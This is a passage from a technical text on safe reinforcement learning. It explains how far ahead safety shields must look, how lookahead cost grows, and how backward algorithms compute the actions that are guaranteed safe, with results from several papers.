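The n-step bound holds only for an absolute guarantee. Suppose the designer accepts a risk of up to 5%, and the agent can either stay in a room or step onto an endless road where it falls into a pit with probability 1 in 10,000 at every step. An agent that stays on the road forever is certain to fall in, but its risk first exceeds 5% after 513 steps, and it would take longer if the probability of falling were lower. This example has only three states, so the number of states alone doesn't bound how far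 ahead a planner with a risk limit has to look.

In *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of the horizon directly. Their agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. Knowing the possible transitions would be enough for an absolute guarantee, but a risk limit requires the probabilities, so the agent estimates them from experience and recomputes its shield every 1,000 episodes. In the horizon tests, the agent estimated each probability as a range, and the shield used the worst values within those ranges.

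With a horizon of h steps, the shield allows an action if some policy can then keep the agent safe for h steps with probability at least 95%. If no action qualifies, the shield allows every action whose probability of staying safe is within one percentage point of the highest. On 5% of training steps, the agent ignores the shield and acts at random so that it can discover routes the shield wrongly blocks.

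There were five environments:

- In *aircraft*, the agent has to keep its height different from that of another plane, which climbs and descends at random.
- In *antlion*, an ant walks around a predator and may slip towards it.
- In *sinkholes*, the agent heads for one of several goals on ground with holes in it.
- In *crossroads*, it chooses between two roads and then follows its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe. The other pays more but carries a risk of slipping into an unsafe state.
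- In *gravity*, it collects rewards at a series of checkpoints near a gravity well, which may drag it in. Later checkpoints are riskier, and the agent can leave early.

The researchers trained 100 agents for each setting. They measured each final policy's reward over 1,000 episodes and used the true model to calculate the probability that an episode would be unsafe. The first five columns of results below give that probability. The last two give the average reward in crossroads and gravity, where reward changed most.

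| Horizon | Aircraft | Antlion | Sinkholes | Crossroads | Gravity | Reward, crossroads | Reward, gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 8.2% | 3.1% | 3.3% | 40.1% | 47.1% | 9.57 | 24.61 |
| 12 | 8.2% | 3.8% | 3.4% | 40.1% | 33.3% | 9.57 | 23.16 |
| 25 | 8.3% | 4.2% | 3.7% | 40.1% | 21.5% | 9.57 | 22.16 |
| 50 | 8.3% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 40.1% | 13.2% | 9.57 | 19.36 |
| 75 | 8.3% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 40.1% | 6.9% | 9.57 | 13.55 |
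| 100 | 8.3% | 4.4% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 4.0% | 5.12 | 8.27 |
| 125 | 8.3% | 4.0% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 2.7% | 5.12 | 5.21 |
| 150 | 8.3% | 3.6% | 3.9% | 0.0% | 2.5% | 5.12 | 3.81 |
| 175 | 8.3% | 3.6% | 3.7% | 0.0% | 2.0% | 5.12 | 2.90 |
| 200 | 8.3% | 3.1% | 3.6% | 0.0% | 1.5% | 5.12 | 1.24 |

Between the shortest and the longest horizon, the reward rose from 14.50 to 14.89 in aircraft and from 48.50 to 57.18 in sinkholes, but it fell from 6.42 to 5.33 in antlion.

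Crossroads behaves like the corridor. With any horizon up to 75, the rate was 40.1%, the same as for an agent without a shield. With a horizon of 100, which covers the whole road, the shield blocked the risky choice and the rate dropped to zero.

Brorholt and colleagues explain the jump only briefly, writing that the environment illustrates deferred risk and that the agent prefers the more rewarding road with horizons of 75 or less. They don't give the slip probabilities, but the danger seems to be concentrated near the end. If the agent were equally likely to slip at every step, a total of 40.1% would mean about 0.5% per step. The risk would then pass 5% by the eleventh step, and a shield with a horizon of 12 would have blocked the road.

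In gravity, each increase in the horizon lowered both the rate of unsafe episodes and the reward. The unsafe rate fell from 47.1% at 6 steps to 1.5% at 200, while the reward fell from 24.61 to 1.24. Some of the lost reward was due to having to estimate the probabilities. At the default horizon of 100, an agent with the same kind of shield but the true probabilities got a reward of 19.86 with 4.5% of episodes unsafe, compared with 8.27 and 4.0% when the probabilities were estimated. Much of this difference is probably because a shield that assumes the worst at every step has more steps at which to be too pessimistic when it looks further ahead.

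Looking further ahead didn't bring every rate below 5% either. In aircraft, where episodes last only 20 steps, the rate stayed above 8% at every horizon. The shield there mostly relied on its fallback rule, which doesn't limit the risk. Even without a fallback, the 5% limit would apply to each decision rather than to the whole run, as with the satellite shields.

### When a short lookahead was enough

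In three of the five environments, a horizon of 6 was about as safe as one of 200. Several other studies have also found that a short lookahead provides much of the benefit of a long one.

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Logic Shields* (Yang, Marra and colleagues, 2023) varies the lookahead in a version of Pacman where the agent collects stars while avoiding fire ghosts. Its shield calculates how likely each action is to be safe and shifts the policy towards the safer ones, rather than blocking actions outright. Looking further ahead requires sensors that detect more distant ghosts and a larger circuit (the compiled form of the shield's rules).

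| Steps ahead | Sensors | Circuit size | Evaluation time (s) | Reward | Violations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 116 | 0.01 | 0.81 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 12 | 1,073 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 24 | 8,246 | 0.66 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| 4 | 40 | 373,676 | 27.39 | – | – |

Rewards and violations are on normalised scales. The second step brought the largest improvement in both, and the third helped a little more, but the agent still ran into ghosts often with three steps of lookahead. For four steps, Yang and colleagues report only the computation required. The two-step version also simplifies the problem by assuming that the agent makes one move and then stands still while the ghosts keep moving, so it doesn't check whether a second move would get the agent away.

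In *Predictive Safety Shield for Dyna-Q Reinforcement Learning*, looking one step further ahead let an agent reach its goal instead of getting stuck. The agent learned a route through a small grid, which obstacles then blocked. Without a shield, the agent crashed into them. With a shield that replaced unsafe moves by stopping, it stayed safe but stood in front of the obstacles indefinitely. The predictive shield instead uses a model to re-plan when the learned route becomes unsafe. With a prediction horizon of zero, the agent was still going in circles after 30 steps, but with a horizon of one it found the new shortest route.

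Extending the horizon to two shortened the average route slightly, from 1.062 to 1.046 times the optimum, but raised the computing time per step from 1.15 to 1.76 seconds. The extra step only helped the agent choose better among safe moves. At every horizon, the safety came from a controller that the researchers supplied, which already encoded which moves were safe in the long run, so even the agent that went in circles never hit anything.

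That controller is easy to provide when obstacles stand still. If an obstacle can move one cell per step, it could be in any of 25 cells after three steps, which is more than half of each test grid. A planner that has to avoid every cell the obstacle might occupy soon runs out of cells it can move to.

For a walking robot, a useful horizon depends on how long a fall takes, since a bad foothold may bring the robot down only several time steps later. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields*, Ju, Peters and Arenz (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot together with a neural network that predicts whether it will stay upright for the next H time steps, where H is the horizon. The robot learned on flat ground and then faced stronger pushes and uneven terrain. A horizon of 25 time steps, or half a second, worked best.

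With 50 steps, the robot tended to do worse, particularly under strong pushes. Predictions that far ahead were harder to learn, and in unfamiliar conditions the network became too cautious and interfered too often. An exact calculation can't lose accuracy this way, because a 50-step check catches every action that fails a 25-step check and may catch others. But the network learns from examples and gives no guarantee at any horizon, so its best horizon is a compromise between missing slow failures and making bad predictions.

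These results don't show that a short lookahead is safe in general. A robot falls within a fraction of a second, and a ghost two cells away can strike within two moves. But the crossroads agent needed to look more than 75 steps ahead, and some safety properties in Atari video games require looking hundreds of frames ahead.

### Every outcome, not the average one

A long enough lookahead can still miss the danger if it follows only one predicted future. Many learned models predict the average of the possible next states because they are trained to minimise squared error. If an agent on thin ice either gets across or falls through, the average is a state somewhere between the two, which may look harmless.

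*Contingency Planning with Latent World Models under Irreversible Outcomes* (Chowdhury, Sakib and colleagues, 2026) proves that no planner can make up for this. The paper measures time in chunks of five actions, and an agent that never reaches the goal uses up the whole episode, which lasts 50 chunks in the paper's ice example. Crossing the ice takes 10 chunks, but with probability 0.5 the agent falls through and gets stuck. The crossing therefore takes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 50 = 30 chunks on average, while a detour always takes 20.

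The proof compares this world with a second one in which the ice is solid. There, stepping onto the ice always leads to the same state, which the proof places exactly at the average of "crossing safely" and "fallen through". The goal is 9 chunks from that state, so the crossing always takes 10. A model that predicts only averages is identical in the two worlds, but the right decisions differ because crossing saves 10 chunks on solid ice and loses 10 on thin ice.

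Suppose the planner crosses with probability q. It has the same information in both worlds, so q is the same in both. On solid ice it loses 10(1 − q) chunks on average by taking the detour too often, and on thin ice it loses 10q by crossing too often. The two losses always add up to 10. In general, if an episode lasts L chunks, a successful crossing takes T and the probability of falling is p, the losses add up to at least

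$$\left\lfloor \frac{p(L-T)}{2} \right\rfloor,$$

where the brackets mean rounding down. More computing power doesn't help, and neither does planning again after every step, because the missing information isn't in the model.

The theorem is about lost time, but the same pair of worlds also answers the safety question. Crossing carries no risk in one world and a risk of p in the other. A planner that knows only the average must either allow the crossing in both worlds, which breaks an absolute safety guarantee, or forbid it in both, which rules out a safe route in the first.

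The remedy is to score each possible future and then average the scores. Chowdhury and colleagues prove that, with exact scores and unlimited samples, this gives the best decision in both worlds. In their experiments, a planner with one predicted future reached the goal in 77.5% of episodes on a simulated ice task, while every planner that sampled several futures succeeded in at least 96.5%. Across four tasks, their full method averaged 70.1% with one future and 91.4% with eight. Even when they let the single-future planner try 20 to 22 times as many plans, to equalize computing time, it stayed 12 to 26 percentage points behind on every task.

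The horizon still mattered in another task, where the agent had to push a block past a pit. The method succeeded only 13.5% of the time, compared with 37.5% for a planner that pushed straight across. The safe route around the pit was usually too long to complete within the method's five-chunk horizon, so avoiding the pit brought no benefit in that time.

A lookahead also has to account for how the agent can react to what happens. Suppose a gust of wind pushes a climber onto a left or a right ledge, and the only safe next move is back towards the middle. No fixed sequence of moves is safe, because going right is correct on the left ledge but fatal on the right one. A climber who sees which ledge they are on can always choose the safe move. A check that considers only fixed sequences would therefore wrongly classify the state before the gust as irrecoverable.

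Eight sampled futures are enough for a planner to notice ice that breaks half the time. But if each future has a 1 in 1,000 chance of a fall, the planner will see no falls in all eight with probability 0.999⁸, or about 99%. For an absolute guarantee, it has to follow every possible outcome of every action it considers, so the tree of futures branches twice at each step, once for the agent's choice and once for chance.

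## What does it cost to search every combination of actions?

The most direct way to carry out a k-step check is to try everything. From the current state, the planner simulates each available action, then each action from every state that results, and so on for H steps. With n actions to choose from at every step, there are

$$n^H$$

sequences in all. The controller of the Atari 2600, a games console from the 1970s, allows 18 different actions. Five robots that can each stay put or move in four directions have 5⁵ = 3,125 joint actions per step, because any choice by one robot can go with any choice by the others.

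| Steps | Lava grid (4 actions) | Atari (18 actions) | Five robots (3,125 joint actions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 18 | 3,125 |
| 2 | 16 | 324 | 9.8 million |
| 5 | 1,024 | 1.9 million | 3.0 × 10¹⁷ |
| 10 | 1.0 million | 3.6 trillion | 8.9 × 10³⁴ |

A planner that checks a million action sequences a second would need about two seconds to search every five-step sequence in an Atari game and 41 days for ten steps. A computer 18 times as fast could look only one step further in the same time.

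These figures count sequences, and many sequences can lead to the same state. In the lava grid, each of the million sequences of ten moves ends in one of 15 cells. When a planner can list the states, it can use dynamic programming to compute one answer per state instead of repeating the work for every sequence that reaches it. A planner may have to search the tree when there are too many states to list, or when it has only a simulator.

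### One good action, every outcome

If each action has up to b possible outcomes, the tree has up to (nb)^H branches. Suppose every cell of a grid is icy, so that each of the four moves has two outcomes. Five steps then give 8⁵ = 32,768 possible histories instead of 1,024.

The agent chooses its actions but not their outcomes, so the search uses the same rule that identified irrecoverable states. A state passes an h-step check if it isn't unsafe and at least one action leads *only* to states that pass an (h − 1)-step check.

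The planner can apply this rule from the ends of the tree back to the start, without comparing complete plans. A five-step plan on the icy grid has to specify one of four actions for each of up to 31 situations, so there can be up to 4³¹, or about 4.6 quintillion, plans to compare.

The rule also lets the planner skip parts of the tree. Once it finds a good action in a state, it can ignore the others, and once it finds a bad outcome of an action, it can drop that action. To prove that the agent can stay safe for five steps, the planner must check one action per state and both of its outcomes, or 2⁵ = 32 histories. To prove that the agent can't, it must find one bad outcome for every action, which takes 4⁵ = 1,024 histories if harm occurs only on the last step. These are the best cases, in which the planner tries the right actions and outcomes first, and both counts still grow exponentially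 with the number of steps.

### Several robots at once

For m robots with n actions each, a joint search over H steps covers n^(mH) sequences. With five robots, five actions each and three steps, that is about 30 billion sequences, while searching for each robot separately covers only 5 × 5³ = 625. But separate searches can't detect when two robots are about to enter the same cell.

In *Model-based Dynamic Shielding for Safe and Efficient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Xiao, Lyu and Dolan (2023) search jointly only when robots are close to one another. Each robot starts with its own shield, which covers the states it can reach in the next k steps. When robots come close, their shields merge into one that checks their joint actions, and it splits again when they move apart. To build a shield, the method models the situation as a k-step game between the robots and their environment and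 computes the positions from which the robots can win. The shield then replaces any joint action that would take the robots out of those positions.

The researchers compared the merging shields with an older method that divides the map into fixed territories, each with its own shield. In grid worlds with four robots, neither method allowed a collision during training. But the fixed shields didn't share information, so robots got stuck waiting at the borders and took longer to reach their targets. In a continuous simulation, 12 agents had to spread out to different targets. The merging shields again prevented every collision, while agents trained with the same algorithm but with collision penalties instead of shields averaged 38.2 collisions.

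If all the robots gather in one place, their shields merge into one, and the method must again search every combination of their actions. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge this and say that they haven't analysed the running time. Their safety proof also covers each shield only until the method rebuilds it. It doesn't show that the new shield will have a safe action, and in a corridor one cell too long, the new shield would have none.

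### Every combination of moves in Atari

In *Shielding Atari Games with Bounded Prescience* (2021), Giacobbe, Hasanbeig and colleagues applied exhaustive search to video games, using a method they compare to a rudimentary chess computer. They had no description of the games' rules, but they had the emulator, a program that imitates the console and can return to an earlier state.

The researchers began by writing 43 safety properties for 30 games (the shorter conference version counts 42 properties and 31 games). Some are general, such as not losing a life, while others are specific to one game, such as not getting hit by a car in Freeway. Their software detected violations from the number of lives left, the score or the pixels on the screen.

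The researchers then tested agents trained with seven leading algorithms. Each game is deterministic once it starts, so they varied the starting point by letting between zero and about 30 frames pass before the agent took over. An agent satisfied a property only if all 30 of its runs were safe. The test is exact for those starting points because each leads to only one possible run.

Only 72 of the 301 combinations of agent and property passed. All the agents violated 24 of the 43 properties. Only four properties held for every agent, and most of those were so easy that random play satisfies them more than half the time. The agents even failed some "shallow" properties, which Giacobbe and colleagues expected a lookahead of ten frames or fewer to protect.

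Their remedy, the bounded-prescience shield, blocks an action if no sequence beginning with that action stays safe for five steps. The agent then takes the remaining action it ranks highest. If every action is blocked, the agent takes the action it originally chose.

With the shield, every agent satisfied all four shallow properties in Giacobbe and colleagues' results: not overheating in Assault, staying in bounds in Double Dunk, not running out of fuel in Gravitar and not surfacing too early in Seaquest. Without it, the average share of safe runs ranged from 5% to 86%, depending on the property. The shield also fixed violations of some harder properties that agents had already satisfied in most runs.

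With DQN, one of the best-known algorithms, 26 of the 43 properties failed in every run, with or without the shield. With IQN, a stronger algorithm, 21 did.

A longer lookahead might have repaired more of them, but the researchers found that the computation required grew exponentially with the number of steps. In Bowling, the property of not missing all the pins requires looking hundreds of frames ahead, presumably because the ball takes that long to reach them. Even if only two actions mattered at each step, 200 steps would give 2²⁰⁰, or about 1.6 × 10⁶⁰, sequences. The trained agents already satisfied this property without help, so the example shows how long the horizon can be, not that the shield failed. For dangers this distant, practical methods often combine a short search with a learned estimate of what happens afterward.

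### Trying the agent's own plan first

In ordinary play, the Atari shield rarely has to search every combination of actions. It first simulates what the agent would do if left alone. If the agent stays safe for five simulated steps, the check ends there, whereas a full search could cover up to 1.9 million sequences. The shield goes back and tries other actions only if the simulation reaches a violation. It also stores the unsafe sequences it has found so it doesn't have to search them again on the next step.

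Giacobbe and colleagues explain that this works because unsafe states are fairly rare and most states have a safe path that is quick to find. The worst case still takes as much computation as before. If only one sequence is safe, the shield may try all the others first. If none is safe, it has to try them all, whatever the order. The search therefore takes more computation when the agent is in more danger.

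A planner with access to the system's equations can sometimes avoid searching every combination of actions. For the gas turbine at humming 2.0, a short calculation ruled out all 81 four-step sequences. That calculation used equations that a black-box simulator doesn't expose.

### A lock that gives no feedback

With only a simulator, exponential search is sometimes unavoidable. Suppose an agent is in a vault with n buttons and must make H presses. One sequence, the combination, opens a room where the agent can wait safely forever, and every other sequence drops it into a pit. Each sequence of presses leads to a different state, and every state before the last press looks harmless.

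Testing one sequence in the simulator shows whether it is the combination but tells the planner nothing about the rest. If someone picked the combination at random, a planner that has tested q sequences has found it with probability

$$\frac{q}{n^H}.$$

On average, the search tests about half of all the sequences, or 1.8 trillion for 18 buttons and ten presses. No method can improve on this, because all the untested sequences are equally likely.

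The simulator returns the same results for this vault and for one with no combination until the planner tests the right sequence. The planner therefore has to test every sequence to establish that a vault is irrecoverable. It could stay safe by keeping the agent out of any vault it hasn't finished searching, but that would also block vaults that have a safe way through, and it wouldn't help an agent that is already inside.

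This result differs from NP-hardness because it counts calls to the simulator, not the computer's own steps. It would therefore hold even on an infinitely fast computer, and even if P equalled NP. But it doesn't apply to a planner that can read the simulator's code, since the combination might be written there.

The vault is hard because a wrong press has no visible effect until the end. *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making* (2023) describes an easier problem, a chain of H + 2 visible states with two actions. The right action moves the agent along the chain and the wrong one ends the attempt. The paper explains that an agent has to guess all H actions at once if it doesn't adapt its exploration. But a planner with a simulator can try both actions in each state and see which one moves forward. For 20 steps, that takes at most 40 simulator calls, compared with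 about a million possible action sequences.

A lock that shows the agent its current state but hides its progress needs a huge number of states. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning with Low-Rank MDPs and Rich Observations* (2021) says this number is usually K^H for K actions and H steps. That is about as many states as action sequences, so listing the states wouldn't shorten the search. If the agent can't see its state, two states are enough. The lock in *When Is Partially Observable Reinforcement Learning Not Scary?* (2022) has one good and one bad hidden state, which look identical until the last of m steps. With A actions, learning to open it takes on the order of A^(m−1) samples.

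Being able to restart from other states doesn't always help either. *The Sample Complexity of Policy Learning with Mu-Resets* (2026) constructs a lock for learners that have this ability, and the number of samples still grows exponentially with the length of the hidden key.

### Sampling the tree

When outcomes are random, a planner with only a simulator can't even list the branches of the tree. Kearns and colleagues showed that it can still choose actions that are nearly as good as possible *on average*, however many states there are. Their method, sparse sampling, simulates each of the n actions C times from the current state. It does the same from each state it reaches, down to a depth of H. The estimated value of a state with h steps to go is

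$$\hat V_h(s) = \max_a \left[ R(s,a) + \gamma\,\frac{1}{C}\sum_{i=1}^{C}\hat V_{h-1}(s_i) \right],$$

where R(s, a) is the reward for action a, the sᵢ are the C sampled next states, γ is the discount factor and the value at the bottom of the tree is zero.

The running time is at most proportional to (nC)^H. C and H depend on the accuracy required, the discount factor and the size of the rewards, but not on the number of states. The method needs only a good estimate of the average value, which a small sample can give even when it poorly represents where an action leads.

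The theorem assumes a simulator that accepts any state and action, bounded rewards and a discount factor below 1. It guarantees an average discounted reward within ε of the best possible from every state, but it does not guarantee zero violations.

With two actions, rewards of at most 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the theorem's formulas give a depth of 101 and about 8.6 trillion samples per action at every node. The resulting upper bound on the running time has more than 1,300 digits. Real problems may need far fewer samples, and Kearns and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the running time. For example, sampling less at deeper levels reduces it to roughly its square root, which is still exponential in the depth. Merging repeated states helps much more if the agent can reach only a few states, because each level of the tree then needs no more nodes than there are reachable states.

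They also prove that no method can avoid exponential growth in general. Their proof uses a lock with two actions, in which the agent descends a branching tree and one randomly chosen leaf holds the only reward. To come within ε of the best value, a planner has to find that leaf, which takes on the order of

$$2^{H}, \quad H = \frac{\log(1/\varepsilon)}{\log(1/\gamma)}$$

calls to the simulator. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, that is about four million. The wide gap between four million and a number with 1,300 digits reflects a question they left open, namely how quickly the cost has to grow as ε shrinks.

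*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes a trade-off between dynamic programming and sparse sampling. Dynamic programming requires computation proportional to the number of states, but this grows only polynomially with the horizon. The computation for sparse sampling doesn't depend on the number of states, but it grows exponentially with the horizon.

In some environments, a planner can avoid both problems. In *Graph Sparse Sampling*, Lev-Yehudi and Indelman (2026) draw one shared set of next states at each step, so the tree never branches. They evaluate every candidate action against this set, weighting each state in proportion to how likely the action is to lead there. They prove that computation then grows only polynomially with the horizon, provided that the shared set overlaps enough with the states each action can lead to, and that values and actions meet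 some further conditions. The vault fails the overlap condition because every sequence leads to a different state, so a shared set of manageable size would miss nearly all of them. Like sparse sampling, the method is designed for average reward.

### Seeing the outcomes in advance

"Lookahead" can also mean that the agent learns the outcomes of random events before it acts. In *On the Hardness of Reinforcement Learning with Transition Look-Ahead* (Pla, Richard and colleagues, 2025), the agent sees which states it would actually reach under every possible sequence of ℓ actions. One of the paper's examples is a navigation app that uses reports from nearby drivers to predict the traffic on each route.

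This differs from a k-step safety check, which computes what *could* happen. On the ice in the lava grid, a safety check shows that every move might end in lava. An agent with one step of transition look-ahead would see which of its four moves would slip, and could choose another. If the outcomes are independent, all four moves would slip only once in a trillion times.

The extra information can also increase reward. Suppose each of two actions independently has an even chance of leading to a state worth 10 and is otherwise worth nothing. An agent that chooses without knowing the outcomes gets 5 on average. One that sees both outcomes first gets 7.5 on average, because at least one is worth 10 three times out of four.

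Pla and colleagues prove that, for ℓ = 1 and given an explicit model, finding the best way to use such information takes polynomial time, even though the number of combinations of next states that the agent might see grows exponentially with the number of actions. The planner can rank all pairs of an action and a next state by their value. The agent then takes the action in the highest-ranked pair it sees, and the probability that a given pair will be the highest-ranked one it sees is easy to calculate. The values come from a linear program, a standard type of optimisation problem. It has exponentially many constraints, but by sorting the pairs, the planner can quickly check whether a proposed solution violates any of them.

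The problem is NP-hard for every fixed ℓ of 2 or more. The theorem explicitly covers ℓ = 2, and the abstract of the version that Pla and colleagues presented at the AISTATS 2026 conference also says that NP-hardness begins there.

The proof starts from a graph in which every point has three links. It is NP-hard to decide whether such a graph contains a set of a given size in which no two points are linked. Pla and colleagues turn the graph into an environment with one state for each point. From a waiting room, the agent can go to a hall, where each action leads to a randomly chosen point. With two steps of look-ahead, it can see from the waiting room which points the hall's actions would lead to. It can accept that selection or wait for a new one, but waiting reduces the eventual reward. To act optimally, it must know which selections are worth accepting. The researchers choose the rewards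 and probabilities so that computing the best achievable value would also determine whether the graph contains such a set.

The difficulty comes from planning for all the different trees that chance might produce, not from the size of the tree the agent sees. With 18 actions and two steps, that tree has only 1 + 18 + 324 = 343 entries. The hardness result concerns exactly optimal reward in the worst case. Pla and colleagues leave open whether good approximations are easy to find, and suggest the hardness may disappear when few transitions are possible or when the discount factor is below 0.5.

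With an explicit model and a fixed k, even a search of the whole tree takes polynomial time, because (nb)^k is a fixed power of numbers no larger than the model itself. The size of the tree therefore doesn't make a k-step safety check NP-hard. The tree becomes exponentially large only when the number of steps grows with the problem.

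## When can all safe actions be computed efficiently?

A planner with an explicit model can find which actions are absolutely guaranteed to be safe by working backwards from the unsafe states, rather than searching a tree of possible futures. A single computation then covers every starting state and every horizon.

### Working backwards from harm

The proof that n steps of lookahead are enough built a list of unsafe and irrecoverable states in rounds. The following algorithm builds the same list, and it sorts the actions too:

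1. Put every unsafe state into a "bad set".
2. Delete every action that has any chance of leading into the bad set.
3. Add every state that has no actions left to the bad set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

The example environment has seven states. G is the only unsafe one, and the agent can go left or right from each of the others. Where the table lists two next states, the agent moves to one of them at random.

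| State | Left leads to | Right leads to |
|---|---|---|
| A | B | E |
| B | A | C |
| C | B | B or D |
| D | E | G |
| E | F | C or F |
| F | G | C or G |

The algorithm finishes in four rounds:

| Round | Deleted actions | New bad state |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | D right, F left, F right | F |
| 2 | E left, E right | E |
| 3 | A right, D left | D |
| 4 | C right | none |

Four of the twelve actions remain: left from A, left or right from B, and left from C. With these, the agent can move between A, B and C forever.

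The action deleted last, going right from C, would be the hardest for a forward search to identify as unsafe. It can take the agent through D, E and F to G, so harm first becomes possible on the fourth step, and a three-step check would allow the move. The backward algorithm finds the danger without a preset horizon.

### Why the surviving actions are exactly the safe ones

Let W be the set of states that the algorithm never adds to the bad set. Every state in W has at least one remaining action, and no remaining action can lead out of W, because the algorithm would have deleted it. So an agent that starts in W and takes only remaining actions stays in W and never reaches an unsafe state.

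Conversely, the earlier proof showed that every policy has some chance of causing harm from a state in the bad set. A deleted action has some chance of leading there, so a policy that might take one is not safe. A policy that starts in W is therefore safe exactly when it uses only surviving actions in the states it can reach. This also holds for policies that use the whole history or pick at random, because the argument doesn't depend on how the policy chooses.

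W is also the largest set in which the agent can stay safe. It contains every set of harmless states in which the agent always has an action that is certain to keep it inside that set. If the algorithm added states from the agent's set to the bad set, the first one added would have an action whose possible outcomes all lie in the agent's set, where no state was bad yet. The algorithm couldn't have deleted that action, so it couldn't have added the state.

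Cano Córdoba (2025) writes in *Towards Responsible AI* that the most permissive winning strategy in such a problem is unique and needs no memory. One table listing the surviving actions for each state describes every safe policy. No such table exists for a risk limit between 0 and 1, because whether an action is acceptable can then depend on what the agent would have done elsewhere, as in the example of the two rooms with deadly doors.

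### Looking at each transition once

A simple implementation scans all transitions in every round. With n states and m transitions, this can take about n × m operations, since there can be nearly n rounds. *The Theory of Universal Graphs for Infinite Duration Games* (2021) describes the standard way to avoid repeated scans, which is to keep a counter for each state.

Here each state's counter holds the number of actions the state has left. The algorithm also stores a list of the transitions into each state. When a state joins the bad set, the algorithm goes through that state's list and deletes the actions the transitions belong to, skipping any it has already deleted. Each deletion lowers the counter of the state that had the action by one, and a state joins the bad set when its counter reaches zero. In the example, E starts with a counter of two. Both of E's actions can lead to F, so when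 F joins the bad set, the algorithm deletes both and E's counter drops to zero.

Each state joins the bad set at most once, so the algorithm handles each transition at most once and its running time is proportional to m, the number of transitions. *Leveraging the Power of Graph Algorithms* (2022) gives the same bound for computing an *attractor*, the set of states from which one player in a game can force a visit to a target. The bad set is an attractor if we treat chance as the player and harm as the target.

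Suppose we want to know which actions let an agent stay safe for 20 steps in an environment with 1,000 states, four actions in each, and deterministic moves. For comparison, a search tree from a single starting state would contain 4²⁰, or about 1.1 trillion, action sequences. These end in at most 1,000 different states, so on average more than a billion sequences end in each one.

A planner that works backwards one step at a time checks each action in each state once per step, or 20 × 1,000 × 4 = 80,000 checks. At a million checks a second, that takes less than a tenth of a second, while going through the sequences would take almost 13 days. The 80,000 checks also cover all 1,000 starting states. With counters, the planner handles at most 4,000 transitions and gets the answer for an unlimited horizon.

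### From written rules to a shield

Designers may have rules about sequences of events rather than a list of unsafe states, and the agent's environment may be too complicated to write down in full. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues (2017) build a small explicit model from a set of safety rules and an *abstraction*, a coarse description of what the environment might do. The rules are written in temporal logic, a formal language with terms such as "always" and "at the next step".

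One of their examples is a hot-water tank that holds 100 litres. Up to 1 litre flows out each second, and 1 to 2 litres flow in each second while the valve is open. The tank must never overflow or run dry. To limit wear, the valve must also keep each setting for at least three seconds.

Whether the agent may switch the valve depends on when it last did so, which can't be determined from the water level alone. The method therefore turns the rules into an *automaton*, a machine with finitely many states that records the history needed to check the rules. It turns the abstraction into another automaton and combines the two. The combined automaton for the tank has 602 states, which fits 100 water levels times six valve histories (open or closed for one, two or at least three seconds), plus one state for a broken rule and one for behaviour that the abstraction excludes.

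The combined model is a *safety game* between two players. In each round, the environment picks an observation and the system responds with an action. The system wins if it never enters an unsafe state. The states from which the system can win form the *winning region*, which is the same set as W. The shield allows an action if it is certain to keep the game in this region.

For the tank, the shield prevents the agent from opening the valve when the water level is above 93 litres. Once open, the valve has to stay open for three seconds, which can add 6 litres, so opening it at 94 litres could fill the tank. When the water gets low, the shield opens the valve and keeps it open until the level reaches at least 4 litres. If the agent closed it at 3 litres, the tank could be empty three seconds later.

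A shield can be *preemptive*, giving the agent a list of safe actions to choose from, or *post-posed*, replacing the agent's chosen action if it is unsafe. When a post-posed shield replaces an action during training, the designer can either penalise the agent for the unsafe choice or credit that choice with the reward that the replacement earned. Either way, the agent may still choose unsafe actions after training, so the shield has to stay in place.

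Alshiekh and colleagues prove that their shields are correct and interfere as little as possible, given the abstraction. For any blocked action, they construct an environment that fits the abstraction and in which the action might lead to a violation, whatever the agent does afterwards. The shield may still block actions that are safe in the real environment. If the real environment does something the abstraction excludes, the guarantee no longer applies. They call the need for an approximate model the main downside of their approach, and argue that it is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state.

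Building the shields took at most two seconds in the experiments for which they report a time:

| Task | Safety rules | Time to build the shield |
|---|---|---|
| Water tank | No overflow, no running dry, at least three seconds per valve setting | Under 1 s |
| 15 × 9 grid | No crash into walls or a moving opponent | 0.6 s |
| 9 × 9 grid | No crash, and no more than two steps in a row on a bomb | 2 s |
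| Simulated car | No crash into a wall | 2 s |

In the grids, only agents without a shield received negative rewards. The shielded car never crashed, while the unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training.

The researchers also built a shield for the Atari game Seaquest, in which the agent steers a submarine. The submarine had to surface before its oxygen ran out, but could not surface while it had plenty of oxygen and no rescued divers on board. The shield prevented all violations of these rules without changing how well the agent learned. It only had to track the submarine's depth, its oxygen and the number of divers, because a shield's size depends on the rules and the abstraction, not on the rest of the game.

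### The best achievable odds

When the agent has no way to guarantee safety, a planner can ask for the highest achievable probability of staying safe. Let pₖ(s) be this probability over the next k steps from state s. It is 0 in every unsafe state. In every other state, p₀ is 1, and each further step follows from the one before:

$$p_{k+1}(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, p_k(s').$$

This is the backward algorithm with numbers in place of "safe" and "bad". For each action, the planner averages over the possible next states, then takes the action with the highest average. Cano Córdoba notes that the result equals one minus the lowest achievable probability of reaching an unsafe state, and that the planner can calculate it separately for each action.

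Suppose that in the seven-state example, both outcomes are equally likely whenever an action's result is random. From A, B and C, the agent can stay safe forever with probability 1. From F, the best option is to go right, which leads to C half the time, so the probability is 0.5. From E, going right gives 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75, and from D, going left to E also gives 0.75. Going right from C, which the absolute guarantee forbids, leaves a probability of 0.875. A shield that accepted a risk of up to 20% per action would allow this move but still block the move from A to E, whose risk is 25%.

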